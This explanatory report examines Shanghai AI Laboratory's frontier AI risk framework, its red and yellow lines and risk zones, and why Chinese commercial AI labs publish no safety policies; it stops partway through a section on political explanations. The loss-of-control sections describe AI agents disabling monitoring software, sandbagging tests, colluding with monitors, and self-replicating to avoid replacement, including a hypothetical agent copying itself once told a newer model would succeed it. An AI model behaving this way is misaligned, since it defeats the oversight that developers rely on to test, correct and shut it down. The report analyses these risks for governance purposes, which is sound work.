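# Shanghai AI Laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework and the Silence of China's Commercial AI Laboratories

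## The question, the laboratory and its partner

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a set of guidelines for organisations that build advanced AI models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute funded by the city of Shanghai, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and governance. They released version 1.0 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. The guidelines cover severe harms, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon or people losing control of an AI system altogether. In its *Special Edition* on the conference, Concordia AI presents version 1.0, which it co-wrote, as China's first comprehensive framework for managing such risks.

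Western developers had started earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first documents of this kind in late 2023, according to the *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, listed dated policies for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the three Chinese developers in the same comparison, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a US research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, counts twelve developers with a published policy, none of them Chinese.

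METR's twelve include Naver, from South Korea, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, so the gap is not simply between the West and everyone else. Both lists come from organisations that work mainly in English and could have missed a document in Chinese, so they are good evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence about any single firm. It is still odd that a state-funded Chinese laboratory published a framework that names loss of control as a risk when China's leading commercial laboratories had published nothing these compilers recognised as a safety policy.

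### Four terms

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models whose capabilities are at or near the most advanced in existence. The set of models that qualify changes quickly. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2025, was a frontier model when version 1.0 of the Shanghai framework came out, but it no longer is because newer models have surpassed it.

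Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applied version 1.0 of the framework to existing models, tested for one route to loss of control, self-replication. In self-replication, an AI agent copies its own parameters, its program code and the software it runs on to other machines without human supervision. The copies would keep running even if people switched off the first machine.

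A company safety policy is a developer's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a similar definition, based on how companies "identify, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". For example, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force in July 2025, described certain levels of capability. One was the ability to significantly help a person with basic technical training build a chemical or biological weapon, and the policy set the safeguards Anthropic had to have in place for a model at that level.

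An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. If DeepSeek found a dangerous ability in its open-weight model DeepSeek-R1-0528, it could take the file off its own pages but could not remove the copies on other people's computers. The laboratory's report covers eighteen models. Eight come from Chinese developers (DeepSeek and Alibaba), and all eight are open-weight. Checks before release matter more for such models because the developer has few remedies afterwards.

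### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled the laboratory on 11 July 2020, the last day of that year's World AI Conference. In *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*, the *China Daily* reporter He Wei (2020) wrote that participants at the ceremony also signed investment deals worth more than 30 billion yuan. The laboratory was thus part of the city's industrial programme from the start. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs. The survey also found a good deal of safety research there, although safety is not the laboratory's stated focus.

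Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime, directed the laboratory until he died in late 2023. The laboratory and SenseTime shared some staff, and Yicai Global's *Shanghai AI Lab, SenseTime Launch Open-Source General Vision AI Platform* reports a joint release. Tang's successor, Zhou Bowen, also came from business. *Bowen Zhou*, his faculty page at Tsinghua University, lists fourteen years at IBM, four at the online retailer JD.com, and then his own company, Frontis.ai, of which it still lists him as founder. The page dates his directorship from April 2024, but the *Profile* of the laboratory by MERICS, a German institute that studies China, gives July 2024, the month he gave his first speech as director at the World AI Conference.

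That month, a year before the framework appeared, he also spoke at a forum that Concordia AI held at the conference. According to Concordia AI's record of the event, he warned of misuse, risks to society as a whole and "potential loss of control". He proposed that safety should advance in step with capability. He calls this idea the 45-degree law because equal progress on both would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph.

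"State-backed" can mean several things in China, and for this laboratory it first means government funding. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* traces funding to the Shanghai municipal government. National funding is possible but less certain, because the survey found only unofficial sources for the claim that the institute is a "national lab". The laboratory's representatives have tended to describe it as national. Tang called it "a new national research institution" in remarks published by the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK), and the laboratory describes itself as "a national-level new-type research institute" in *About Shanghai AI Laboratory*, on China University Jobs.

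"New-type" is an administrative category, and MERICS places the laboratory in it under the English name "New R&D Institutes". The category does not fix a legal form. Guidelines that China's science ministry issued in 2019 allow such an institute to register as a public institution, a non-profit organisation or a company. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission registers these institutes and evaluates their performance, and it had 36 registered at its latest count. In another report, the Commission promises long-cycle funding to those that carry out strategic tasks. These rules apply to the category as a whole, so they make steady public funding likely for the laboratory but do not show how much it receives.

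The laboratory also has non-financial ties to government. In July 2024 it announced a joint Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory with the municipal government. Zhou is vice-chairman of a committee on AI standards at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists the laboratory under "State-backed Labs" among the founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the coalition that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Despite these ties, the laboratory is not a regulator, and its guidelines are not binding simply because it publishes them. It is also not part of the ministry, unlike the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests AI models.

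It is reasonable to infer that the laboratory could survive without customers, but this is only an inference, because none of the sources cited here gives its budget or income. The Diplomat's *The Future of State-Sponsored AI Research in China* (2023) sharply distinguished regional laboratories financed by city governments, including Shanghai's, from the AI laboratories of Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, whose job was to raise their owners' profits. The article also left technological leaps to the state and "last-mile commercialization" to private firms. That division looks outdated now that MERICS (2025) has described China as closing in on the United States in AI models, with DeepSeek as its example of a developer, but the difference in funding has held up better. The laboratory's products also fit a grant-funded institute. They include OpenCompass, an open platform for testing language models,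 and SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model with extra safety training that was announced together with the framework. The laboratory also makes the InternLM language models and the InternVL models for images and text, which LLMpeople's *Shanghai AI Laboratory*, an anonymous directory of researchers, associates with open technical reports.

### Concordia AI

The framework's other author, Concordia AI, is a much smaller organisation. In the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1* (2023), it calls itself a social enterprise and an independent institution, "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political groups". It gives expert advice on AI safety and governance, supports researchers in China who work on the subject and promotes cooperation with other countries. The statement rules out government and political funding but does not say where Concordia AI's income comes from.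 Because Concordia AI also reports on Chinese AI companies, it would be useful to know who pays for its advice and whether those companies are among its clients.

Concordia AI's influence comes from its contacts in China and abroad. *Brian Tse*, a profile by the British research centre GovAI, records that Concordia AI's founder and chief executive advises the World AI Conference and sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages. He is also an affiliate of GovAI and a former senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, a US non-profit. In March 2024 Concordia AI and CAICT jointly asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier risks. At the forum where Zhou spoke that July, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government gave the opening remarks, and the speakers included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of the Frontier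 Model Forum. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists Concordia AI among its author affiliations, alongside Oxford, MIT and Stanford.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state money, produced the framework with Concordia AI, which knew closely what Anthropic, OpenAI and their critics had already written. The framework's resemblance to Western safety policies is therefore unsurprising. Much of what English readers know about AI safety in China, including the account of the framework's launch, comes from Concordia AI's newsletter. The newsletter is detailed and often critical of official documents, but Concordia is an interested party on this subject because it helped produce the framework.

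### The commercial laboratories

The seven companies that matter most here make money in quite different ways. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It gives its models away and charges developers to use them on its servers. Z.AI, which was called Zhipu until 2025, began as an offshoot of Tsinghua University and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It makes most of its money by installing models for businesses and public bodies. MiniMax, in Shanghai, listed in Hong Kong the same month and relies on consumer apps, including AI companions and video generation, and on paid access for developers. Moonshot, in Beijing, belongs to its founders and private investors, including Alibaba, and sells subscriptions to its Kimi chatbot and access to the models behind it.

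The other three are large technology groups for which AI is one business among many. Alibaba, listed in New York and Hong Kong, earns its money mainly from online retail and cloud computing, and its open-weight Qwen models help attract cloud customers. ByteDance, still privately held, earns most of its income from advertising on Douyin, TikTok and its other apps. Tencent, listed in Hong Kong, earns its money from games, advertising and payments. All three can pay for large-scale AI spending out of other income. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* puts Alibaba's planned spending on cloud and AI hardware at more than 380 billion yuan over three years.

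Commercial laboratories can still have ties to the state. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes government venture funds as a regular source of money for Chinese AI start-ups. But these firms have to answer to customers and investors, or to an owner who covers their losses, and as far as anyone can tell, Shanghai AI Laboratory does not.

### What the framework is a counterexample to

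A rule that no Chinese developer may talk in public about losing control of AI probably does not explain the companies' silence, because the framework appears to be a counterexample. Zhou announced it in a keynote speech at a session that his laboratory organised with a Shanghai district government. A vice-minister of science and technology also spoke at the session.

Narrower explanations of the companies' silence are consistent with what happened in July 2025. Perhaps a laboratory with the city's backing can safely say things that a private firm cannot, or perhaps the firms are free to publish but see no profit in it. The framework is evidence against these explanations only to the extent that the laboratory resembles the companies, and in one respect it clearly behaved differently from them and from Anthropic. A company's safety policy covers its own models, whereas the eighteen models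 in the laboratory's first report all came from other developers.

To make these explanations testable, this report defines "silence" narrowly, as the absence of a public company document on how the firm would recognise and handle severe risks, including loss of control. A firm can be silent in this sense even if it runs safety tests in private, publishes research on making chatbots refuse harmful requests, or has signed a pledge. By July 2025, twenty-two Chinese companies had signed a set of voluntary safety commitments that CAICT promotes, but the text did not define its "frontier" risks, and Concordia AI found the companies' accounts of how they carried out the commitments "relatively generic". A document in either Chinese or English would end a firm's silence, and any statement that a company is silent needs a date because the firm could publish one at any time.

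## What the framework says

The Shanghai framework sets out six stages for a developer to go through with each general-purpose model: risk identification, risk thresholds, risk analysis, risk evaluation, risk mitigation and risk governance. The developer lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, decides which outcomes would be unacceptable, tests the model, sorts it into a green, yellow or red zone, adds safeguards to match, and makes specific people in the organisation responsible for the whole process. Concordia AI listed the same six stages when version 1.0 came out in July 2025, and version 2.0 kept them.

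*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for open-weight models, describes much of version 2.0. It goes through the six stages and explains where a rule stops working once anyone can download the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work at Z.AI and at Concordia AI, the Shanghai framework's co-author, so they are not independent judges of it.

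Shanghai AI Lab calls the framework SafeWork-F1. Its project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, also lists an "F1.5", which is a new round of tests on more recent models, not a new edition of the rules. The lab published F1.5 in February 2026 as version 1.5 of its technical report.

### Risk identification

The developer starts by finding and describing the ways its model could do severe harm. Tse and colleagues mention two established methods. One is threat modelling, or working out who or what could cause a harm and by what steps. The other is to start from a ready-made list of risks. The framework supplies one, which sorts risks into four classes by where the danger comes from. The table gives an invented example of each class.

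| Risk class | Where the danger comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious people outside the developer | A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network |
| Loss of control | The model's own tendency to undermine control | An AI agent disables the software that monitors it |
| Accident | An operator's error or the model's misjudgement | A model that helps run a power grid misreads a fault and cuts off a city |
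| Systemic | A poor fit between the technology and existing institutions | Many employers automate the same work faster than welfare systems can adjust |

The laboratory defines loss of control broadly, to cover one or more general-purpose AI systems that come to operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The project page divides this into an active form, in which AI systems work against the people who supervise them, and a passive form, in which human oversight gradually shrinks. In a passive case, a bank might let a model approve small loans, then large ones, and then dismiss the staff who could have checked its decisions. This could happen without the model resisting anyone, so the danger listed for loss of control as a whole, a "control-undermining propensity" in the model, fits the active form much better than the passive one.

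The laboratory's tests have the same bias. It evaluates models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, scheming, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and fraud by groups of AI agents. All seven concern what models can do or tend to do. None measures how far people have stopped checking a model's work, so the tests omit passive loss of control, which the definition includes. Of the other risks the framework lists, accidents in infrastructure have no test of their own, and only the work on groups of agents comes close to systemic risk.

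This is partly a limit of laboratory testing. A developer can't find out whether a bank keeps enough loan officers by questioning a model, because that depends on the bank. But it means the framework's thresholds help a developer much more with some risks than with others.

### Red lines and yellow lines

For each serious risk on the list, the developer needs to know what result would be too dangerous. The framework calls this unacceptable outcome a red line. It also uses yellow lines, which are early-warning indicators, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards.

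The yellow line is older than the framework. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed it as a signal that a system's capabilities were approaching a dangerous level. Models below the line would need only basic testing, while those above it would need more rigorous checks and safety procedures. The paper presented the idea as a complement to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and argued that scientists would first have to agree on what the risks were and where the lines should go. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI drew lines in 2025 without waiting for that agreement. This seems reasonable, since a provisional line gives other researchers a specific proposal to dispute.

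To decide whether a model has crossed a red line, a developer has to judge from test results whether the harmful outcome has become possible. It can't let the model help with a real biological attack to find out. The yellow line is meant to warn the developer while there is still time to act. In practice, most testing is therefore about yellow lines, and a finding that a model has crossed a red line rests on an argument as well as a score.

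Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Tse and colleagues adopt these lines for open-weight models and refer readers to version 2.0 for the exact wording. Their list of domains omits accidents and systemic risks. The laboratory's tests show more concretely what counts as evidence in each domain. The last four tests in the table are grouped under loss of control by inference from what they measure.

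| Domain in version 2.0 | What the laboratory tests |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking exercises with a hidden target, and attacks that the model carries out by itself |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge and reasoning, and the ability to find and fix faults in laboratory procedures |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changes in the opinions of people or other models after a dialogue |
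| Loss of control | Scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion among AI agents |

The biological and chemical tests show why a developer would want several indicators for one domain. A model may know a great deal of textbook biology but be unable to explain why an experiment failed, which would be more useful to someone who already has the textbooks. A test of knowledge alone could therefore flag a model that adds little to what a library offers, or miss one that gives practical help.

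### The lines for loss of control

By the definition of this risk class, the outcome to avoid is AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. A chatbot that ignores an instruction does not meet that description, nor does an agent that deletes the wrong files, provided that someone can stop it and repair the damage.

Version 1.0 treats four behaviours as warning signs of this outcome and has red lines and early-warning indicators for them: uncontrolled autonomous AI research and development, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion. Each would weaken a different means of human control.

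Developers normally test a model and decide that it is safe enough before they use it. A model that can carry out AI research outside the limits its developer intended could change itself or build another system that nobody has tested. The earlier test results would then no longer apply to the system in use.

Deception makes the tests less reliable. The laboratory looks for dishonesty under pressure and for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that sandbags on a hacking exercise will look safe in that domain. Tse and colleagues say that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A warning about deception should therefore make a developer less confident in that model's good results in every other area. The seven areas are not independent, although they look it in a table of results.

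Self-replication threatens the ability to switch a system off, because the copies would keep running. The laboratory tests both whether an agent can copy itself when asked (capability) and whether it tends to do so unprompted (propensity). An agent with the capability but not the propensity is still a concern, because a malicious user could tell it to copy itself. In the framework's terms, this would begin as misuse, even if it ended in a loss of control.

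Collusion matters because developers often use one AI system to check another, and the check adds nothing if the two cooperate against the people relying on them. The laboratory tests groups of agents that commit fraud in a social setting, which is quite different from a monitoring system inside an AI company. The test can show that models will cooperate in wrongdoing, but it gives only indirect evidence about whether a monitor would cover up for the model it monitors.

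When a model crosses a yellow line, Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 report calls for strengthened mitigations and controlled deployment. For a red-zone result, it requires the developer to suspend development "and/or" deployment. Keeping the model off the market can prevent most misuse by outsiders. But a model that schemes against its developer could do harm on the developer's own computers before any release, especially if employees use it to write code or run experiments. Suspending deployment alone would leave that danger in place, so for loss of control it makes more sense to read "and/or" strictly and suspend both.

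### Risk analysis: one capability in two settings

In risk analysis, the developer finds out whether a model has crossed a yellow line. Tse and colleagues recommend analysing risks before development and again before deployment, then monitoring continuously. Before development there is no model to test, so the developer has to work from its plans, such as the model's size and training data, and it can test the finished model before deployment. Monitoring after release can detect uses that the tests did not anticipate, and the results inform the analysis of the next model.

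The method is called E-T-C analysis after the three things it considers together. The deployment environment is where and how the model runs, including its users, the rules that apply to it and the people who can oversee it. The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible when the model runs without extra safeguards. Tse and colleagues pay special attention to bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether someone can cause a given harm.

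Suppose, for example, that an AI agent can copy its own parameters to another computer and start them there when told to. A software company uses this agent through the developer's online service, and the parameters stay on the developer's servers, where the agent can't access them. The agent works in a closed environment without an internet connection, and an employee approves each command. The agent has the enabling capability but no way to use it in this environment. If tests also found no tendency to copy itself or resist being switched off, the developer could reasonably put this deployment in the green zone.

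Now suppose the company runs the same agent on its own machines. The agent can read the disk that holds its parameters, has a password for renting cloud servers, and works overnight unsupervised. Its capability is the same as before, but the environment now contains everything it would need to make a working copy of itself. The deployment belongs in the yellow zone, and the company should at least take away the password or have someone approve new servers. If tests then showed that the agent copied itself without instructions after learning that a newer model would replace it, the threat source would have changed too. All the conditions for the harm would then be present, and the deployment would belong in the red zone.

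E-T-C analysis is therefore more informative than a capability score, but it also makes the zones harder to interpret. In its 2025 report, Shanghai AI Lab assigned whole models to the green and yellow zones. Many of those models were open to download, and the laboratory couldn't know every setting in which people would run them. The zone for such a model describes its risk only under the conditions the tests assumed, so a green result doesn't show that the model is safe to run with wider access than the testers gave it.

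For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues resolve this by asking developers to assume the worst case and assess what a well-resourced user could get the model to do after further training, as well as how it behaves as released. They also want thresholds to apply at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for models on a company's servers, because release makes a model available to every kind of user in every kind of environment at once.

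The framework adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Better network security, public education about disinformation and screening of orders for synthetic DNA would all increase it. Under the framework, environment, threat source and capability together determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk the society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more risk than society can absorb. The framework gives no formula for this comparison and recommends an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension.

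The fourth dimension, resilience, is probably an addition to version 2.0 for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues credit version 2.0 with the red and yellow lines but present the four dimensions as part of their own framework. They don't explicitly say that version 2.0 omits resilience. Under this dimension, the same model could be acceptable in a country with strong defences and unacceptable in one without them, but publishing its weights makes it available in both.

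### Risk evaluation: the three zones

After the analysis, the developer assigns the model to a zone, which determines what the developer must do. Shanghai AI Lab's report on version 1.0 and the description by Tse and colleagues a year later differ slightly in wording.

| Zone | Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Tse and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is manageable; deploy as usual and keep monitoring | Safe to deploy with standard measures |
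| Yellow | Strengthen mitigations and control deployment | Add safeguards and obtain authorisation |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Take extraordinary measures, such as restricting development and deployment |

The most noticeable difference is in the red zone. Restricting a model is weaker than suspending it, since a company could restrict a dangerous model by releasing it to fewer customers. This doesn't show that version 2.0 is more lenient, because Tse and colleagues were summarising a general approach. In their own rules for open-weight models, they call for developers to suspend or postpone a release that crosses a red line until they have evaluated the model again.

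The yellow zone gives a developer the most to decide. Tse and colleagues label the zones "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "unacceptable", and a yellow-zone risk is tolerable only if particular safeguards are in place. The developer is supposed to add safeguards, measure the remaining risk and repeat until the risk is acceptable. A model in the yellow zone could then be sold, perhaps with fewer functions or to a smaller group of customers. The framework therefore does not require developers to stop whenever a warning appears. If it did, it would have little chance of adoption, because the laboratory had already placed some existing models in the yellow zone in July 2025.

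If a developer may keep working until the remaining risk looks acceptable, it has a strong incentive to overestimate its own safeguards. The effect of a safeguard is often harder to measure than a capability. A test can show that a model solves a hacking exercise, but whether a filter will stop determined criminals depends on how it handles attacks that nobody has tried yet. The rule works only if the person judging the remaining risk is willing to delay a release.

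Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk over several releases can add up, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. A company that compares each new model only with its last one might never find a large enough change to justify a delay. They recommend that developers periodically review the longer trend and check whether their threshold for release is still right.

### Risk mitigation

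Version 2.0 gives three main ways to reduce risk in the yellow zone. The developer can check who its customers are (what banks call "know your customer"), restrict what users send to the model through its online service and what the model sends back, and supervise where and how customers deploy the model.

Together these measures would do a lot to prevent misuse. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon would have to give a name, get the request past a filter and escape any later review of the account. But all three measures work only if users reach the model through the developer. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't check that person's identity, filter the requests or close the account. Tse and colleagues identify this as the sharpest difference between their open-weight framework and version 2.0.

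All eight Chinese models in the laboratory's first report were open-weight. A company that releases its models' weights could not have adopted the yellow-zone rules as its own policy and followed them. It would have needed different rules or a different way of releasing its models. That may have made the framework less attractive to the firms it was closest to, although it can't explain why they published no other policy.

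The tools also suit misuse better than loss of control. Knowing a customer's identity helps little if the danger comes from the model itself. Filters might catch some harmful commands, but a model that deceives its supervisors may also learn to word commands so that they get past the filters. Supervising the deployment is more useful because it can keep an agent from accessing its own parameters or passwords it doesn't need.

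The laboratory has also researched safeguards inside the model. SafeWork-R1's developers trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and claimed that this gave it "intrinsic safety reasoning". Another project, SafeWork-V1, tries to verify by formal methods that code written by AI agents does what it should. Both projects accompany the framework, but developers can follow it without using them. If they worked well, they would fill an important gap, because a safeguard inside a model can stay with it wherever it runs. However, Tse and colleagues report that a few steps of further training can often remove current safeguards of this kind from open-weight models.

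### Risk governance

Governance is the last stage on the list, but it applies to all the others. A developer needs people who can decide that a test result is serious and delay a release that the sales department wants. Version 2.0 relies on the developer's own risk committees, review boards and clear lines of accountability for this. Tse and colleagues describe the aim as making sure that the developer carries out the whole process, monitors it and adapts it as capabilities and threats change.

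These bodies matter most in the yellow zone, where release depends on authorisation. Authorisation adds little if it comes from the team that built the model, and a good deal more if it comes from a review board with its own access to test results and the power to refuse. Either arrangement could appear on an organisation chart as "internal governance", so the existence of a committee is weak evidence that anyone can stop a release.

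The project page also recommends periodic re-evaluation, which starts again from risk identification, and a dated record of each assessment. A model in the green zone in January may need a new assessment in June if customers have connected it to new software, even though its parameters are the same. Tse and colleagues suggest triggers for open-weight developers: new training data or methods, a different model architecture, new abilities to use tools or act as an agent, and a change in how the model is released. These triggers are easier to check than a promise to reassess "regularly", though people outside a company may still be unable to hold it to them.

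### The AI-45° Law

The framework's underlying principle is Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law, that safety should advance in step with capability. Zhou meant this as a rule people ought to follow, not as an observation that safety does keep up.

The 45-degree line is easy to remember but hard to turn into a measurement, because capability and safety each have many benchmarks and no agreed unit. Anyone could make the same history look steeper or flatter by stretching one axis of the graph. Concordia AI's description of the idea as "proportional progress" is easier to defend than the exact angle.

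Equal progress would not be enough if safety started out behind. Suppose, for illustration, that a model scores 6 for capability and 2 for safety, and that both scores then rise by 3, to 9 and 5. The developer has followed the 45-degree rule, but the gap is still 4 points, and the model may be able to do more damage because it is more capable. Developers therefore also need a separate limit on how much risk is acceptable.

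The red and yellow lines provide that second rule. They apply at a fixed level of danger, however fast safety research moves, so a developer with an excellent record of safety work would still have to suspend a model in the red zone. In this respect the framework is stricter than the slogan that guides it. The slogan can also be read as an argument for spending more on safety without delaying capability, which helps explain its appeal to officials who want both. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, the Chinese government's main economic planning body, praised the law as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

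Zhou has since tried to make the idea more specific. According to Concordia AI, his 2025 keynote proposed a scale from L1 to L5 for general AI, with safety standards for the different levels. A system at L4, which he called "Architect", could outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields and should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities" to keep it safe. This ties a safety requirement to a level of capability, but the requirement would be hard to test because it is unclear what a system would have to do to demonstrate such an ability.

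### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

The two versions have the same basic design. The six stages, the red and yellow lines and the three zones were in place in 2025. The four risk classes also predate version 2.0. The laboratory's project page included them when F1.5 was its current release.

The clearest change in version 2.0 is that loss of control is now a domain with its own red lines. Version 1.0 sorted the dangers with red lines into seven areas, and four of them (AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion) described things a model might do on the way to a loss of control. The new grouping is an improvement if it leads developers to consider those four behaviours together. Self-replication is much more worrying in a model that also deceives its testers, and developers could miss that combination in seven separate results.

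The framework now sets separate red lines for chemical and biological risks. This makes sense because the two kinds of weapon need different materials and skills, and a model might help with one and not the other. The persuasion domain is now called "large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation". The longer name seems meant to cover mass disinformation and serious deception, but not the ordinary persuasion found in advertisements.

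The definition of a red line also seems to have changed. Shanghai AI Lab described red lines in 2025 as "intolerable thresholds", while Tse and colleagues describe those of version 2.0 as unacceptable outcomes. Outcomes are easier to explain to the public and will not go out of date when a benchmark does, but thresholds are easier to check. A developer that wants to use the red lines in practice will need to state which test results would convince it that an outcome had become possible.

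### Superintelligence, self-improvement and extinction

The laboratory presents the framework in fairly restrained language. Its stated subject is "potential severe risks" from general-purpose AI models. The words "superintelligence" and "extinction" do not appear on the project page, in the abstract of the laboratory's 2025 report or in the main text by Tse and colleagues. These documents are shorter than the framework or adapt it for another purpose, so the words may still appear in either version of the framework itself, but such ideas are not part of the case these documents make for using it.

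Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system does so again, is closer to the framework's subject. None of those three texts uses the phrase, and the nearest term is "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D", which covers a model doing AI research outside its intended limits. Such research would be a necessary part of that process, but the term does not imply that progress would speed up or that the result would be far more capable than people, so a developer could accept the warning line and reject those predictions.

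The project page does use the word "catastrophic" in its definition of accidents, where one failure in critical infrastructure sets off others. For loss of control, it has only the phrase about systems outside anyone's control. That phrase doesn't mention human extinction, but it describes something that could be permanent, because "no clear path to regaining control" leaves open whether people would ever find one. Others at the 2025 World AI Conference were more direct about how people might lose control. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed China's Politburo that April, warned that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

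## Three explanations of the companies' silence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence collected until 3 June 2026, found no published safety framework from Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.AI, three of China's leading AI companies. Version 1.0 of the Shanghai framework had come out almost a year earlier.

The companies may have decided that a safety policy would cost more than it brought in. They may fear the political consequences of publishing one. Or they may hardly have thought about it, because Chinese regulators already tell them which risks to test for. Few people have argued for any of these explanations at length, and some of the best-informed observers combine them.

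### Commercial choice

The argument that the companies' silence is a commercial choice starts from the Shanghai framework. If a laboratory that close to the state can publish red lines for loss of control, the subject is evidently not forbidden, so a company that doesn't discuss it has chosen not to. The rest of the argument explains why a company would make that choice. The full argument is reconstructed here because the analysts who come closest to this view each give only part of it.

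A safety policy commits a developer to expensive tests. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, want Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory. The tests they describe include long tasks for AI agents and human uplift studies, which measure how much more people can do with a model than with other tools. Both need specialists and time, and a rival that skips them can release its model sooner. Pausing development after a bad result costs even more. Zhang and colleagues cite the governance researcher Schuett, who argues that this expense gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially.

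A company that makes no safety promises cannot be accused of retreating from them, and Anthropic's experience would not encourage others to make any. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems (roughly, that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade of the nine companies in the index, but complained of a "moving goalpost" at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

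The benefits of a policy also seem smaller in China. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, says American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising. An investor who believes a model could soon be dangerous may also believe it will be very valuable. In a September 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, described Chinese entrepreneurs as less interested in when AI will match human abilities than in practical applications and profits. If he is right, it is harder to attract investors in China by warning that a model could soon be dangerous.

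Western developers increasingly have a legal reason to publish as well. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and New York will do the same from January 2027. China has no such duty, so Zhang and colleagues propose a similar one.

The best evidence for commercial choice comes from companies outside China. Mistral, the leading European AI developer, also had no published framework in the 2026 index, where it came last. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. By Zhang and colleagues' count, eight of the twenty signatories had still not done so around the end of 2025. Only three of the twenty were Chinese (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI), so at least five of the eight had some reason other than Chinese politics.

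Cost does not easily explain why the Chinese companies have not published even a weak policy, since a weak policy need not cost much. Elon Musk's company xAI has one, with thresholds that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged "effectively non-binding". Someone who explains the silence as a commercial choice could reply that the policy didn't benefit xAI much, because the company still got a failing grade.

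According to Chang and Hsiao, the *South China Morning Post* cited unnamed sources in reporting that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. If this is true, DeepSeek had already paid for at least some testing and avoided only the publicity. Miles Kodama, who wrote the paper on emergency preparedness with Zhang, is sceptical. In a blog post, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, he puts the chance that DeepSeek privately runs state-of-the-art tests of dangerous capabilities at less than one in five. Even if it does, it could be withholding the results to avoid worrying either customers or officials, and the newspaper's report does not show which.

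### Political constraint

The simplest political explanation is a blanket prohibition on Chinese developers discussing loss of control over AI in public. This explanation has no obvious defender, so its strongest version also has to be reconstructed.

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to register the model with the government and pass a security assessment. Officials at the regulator in charge, the Cyberspace Administration of China, could tell companies privately that talk of machines escaping human control was unwelcome, without publishing a ban. Outsiders would notice only that the companies didn't talk about it.

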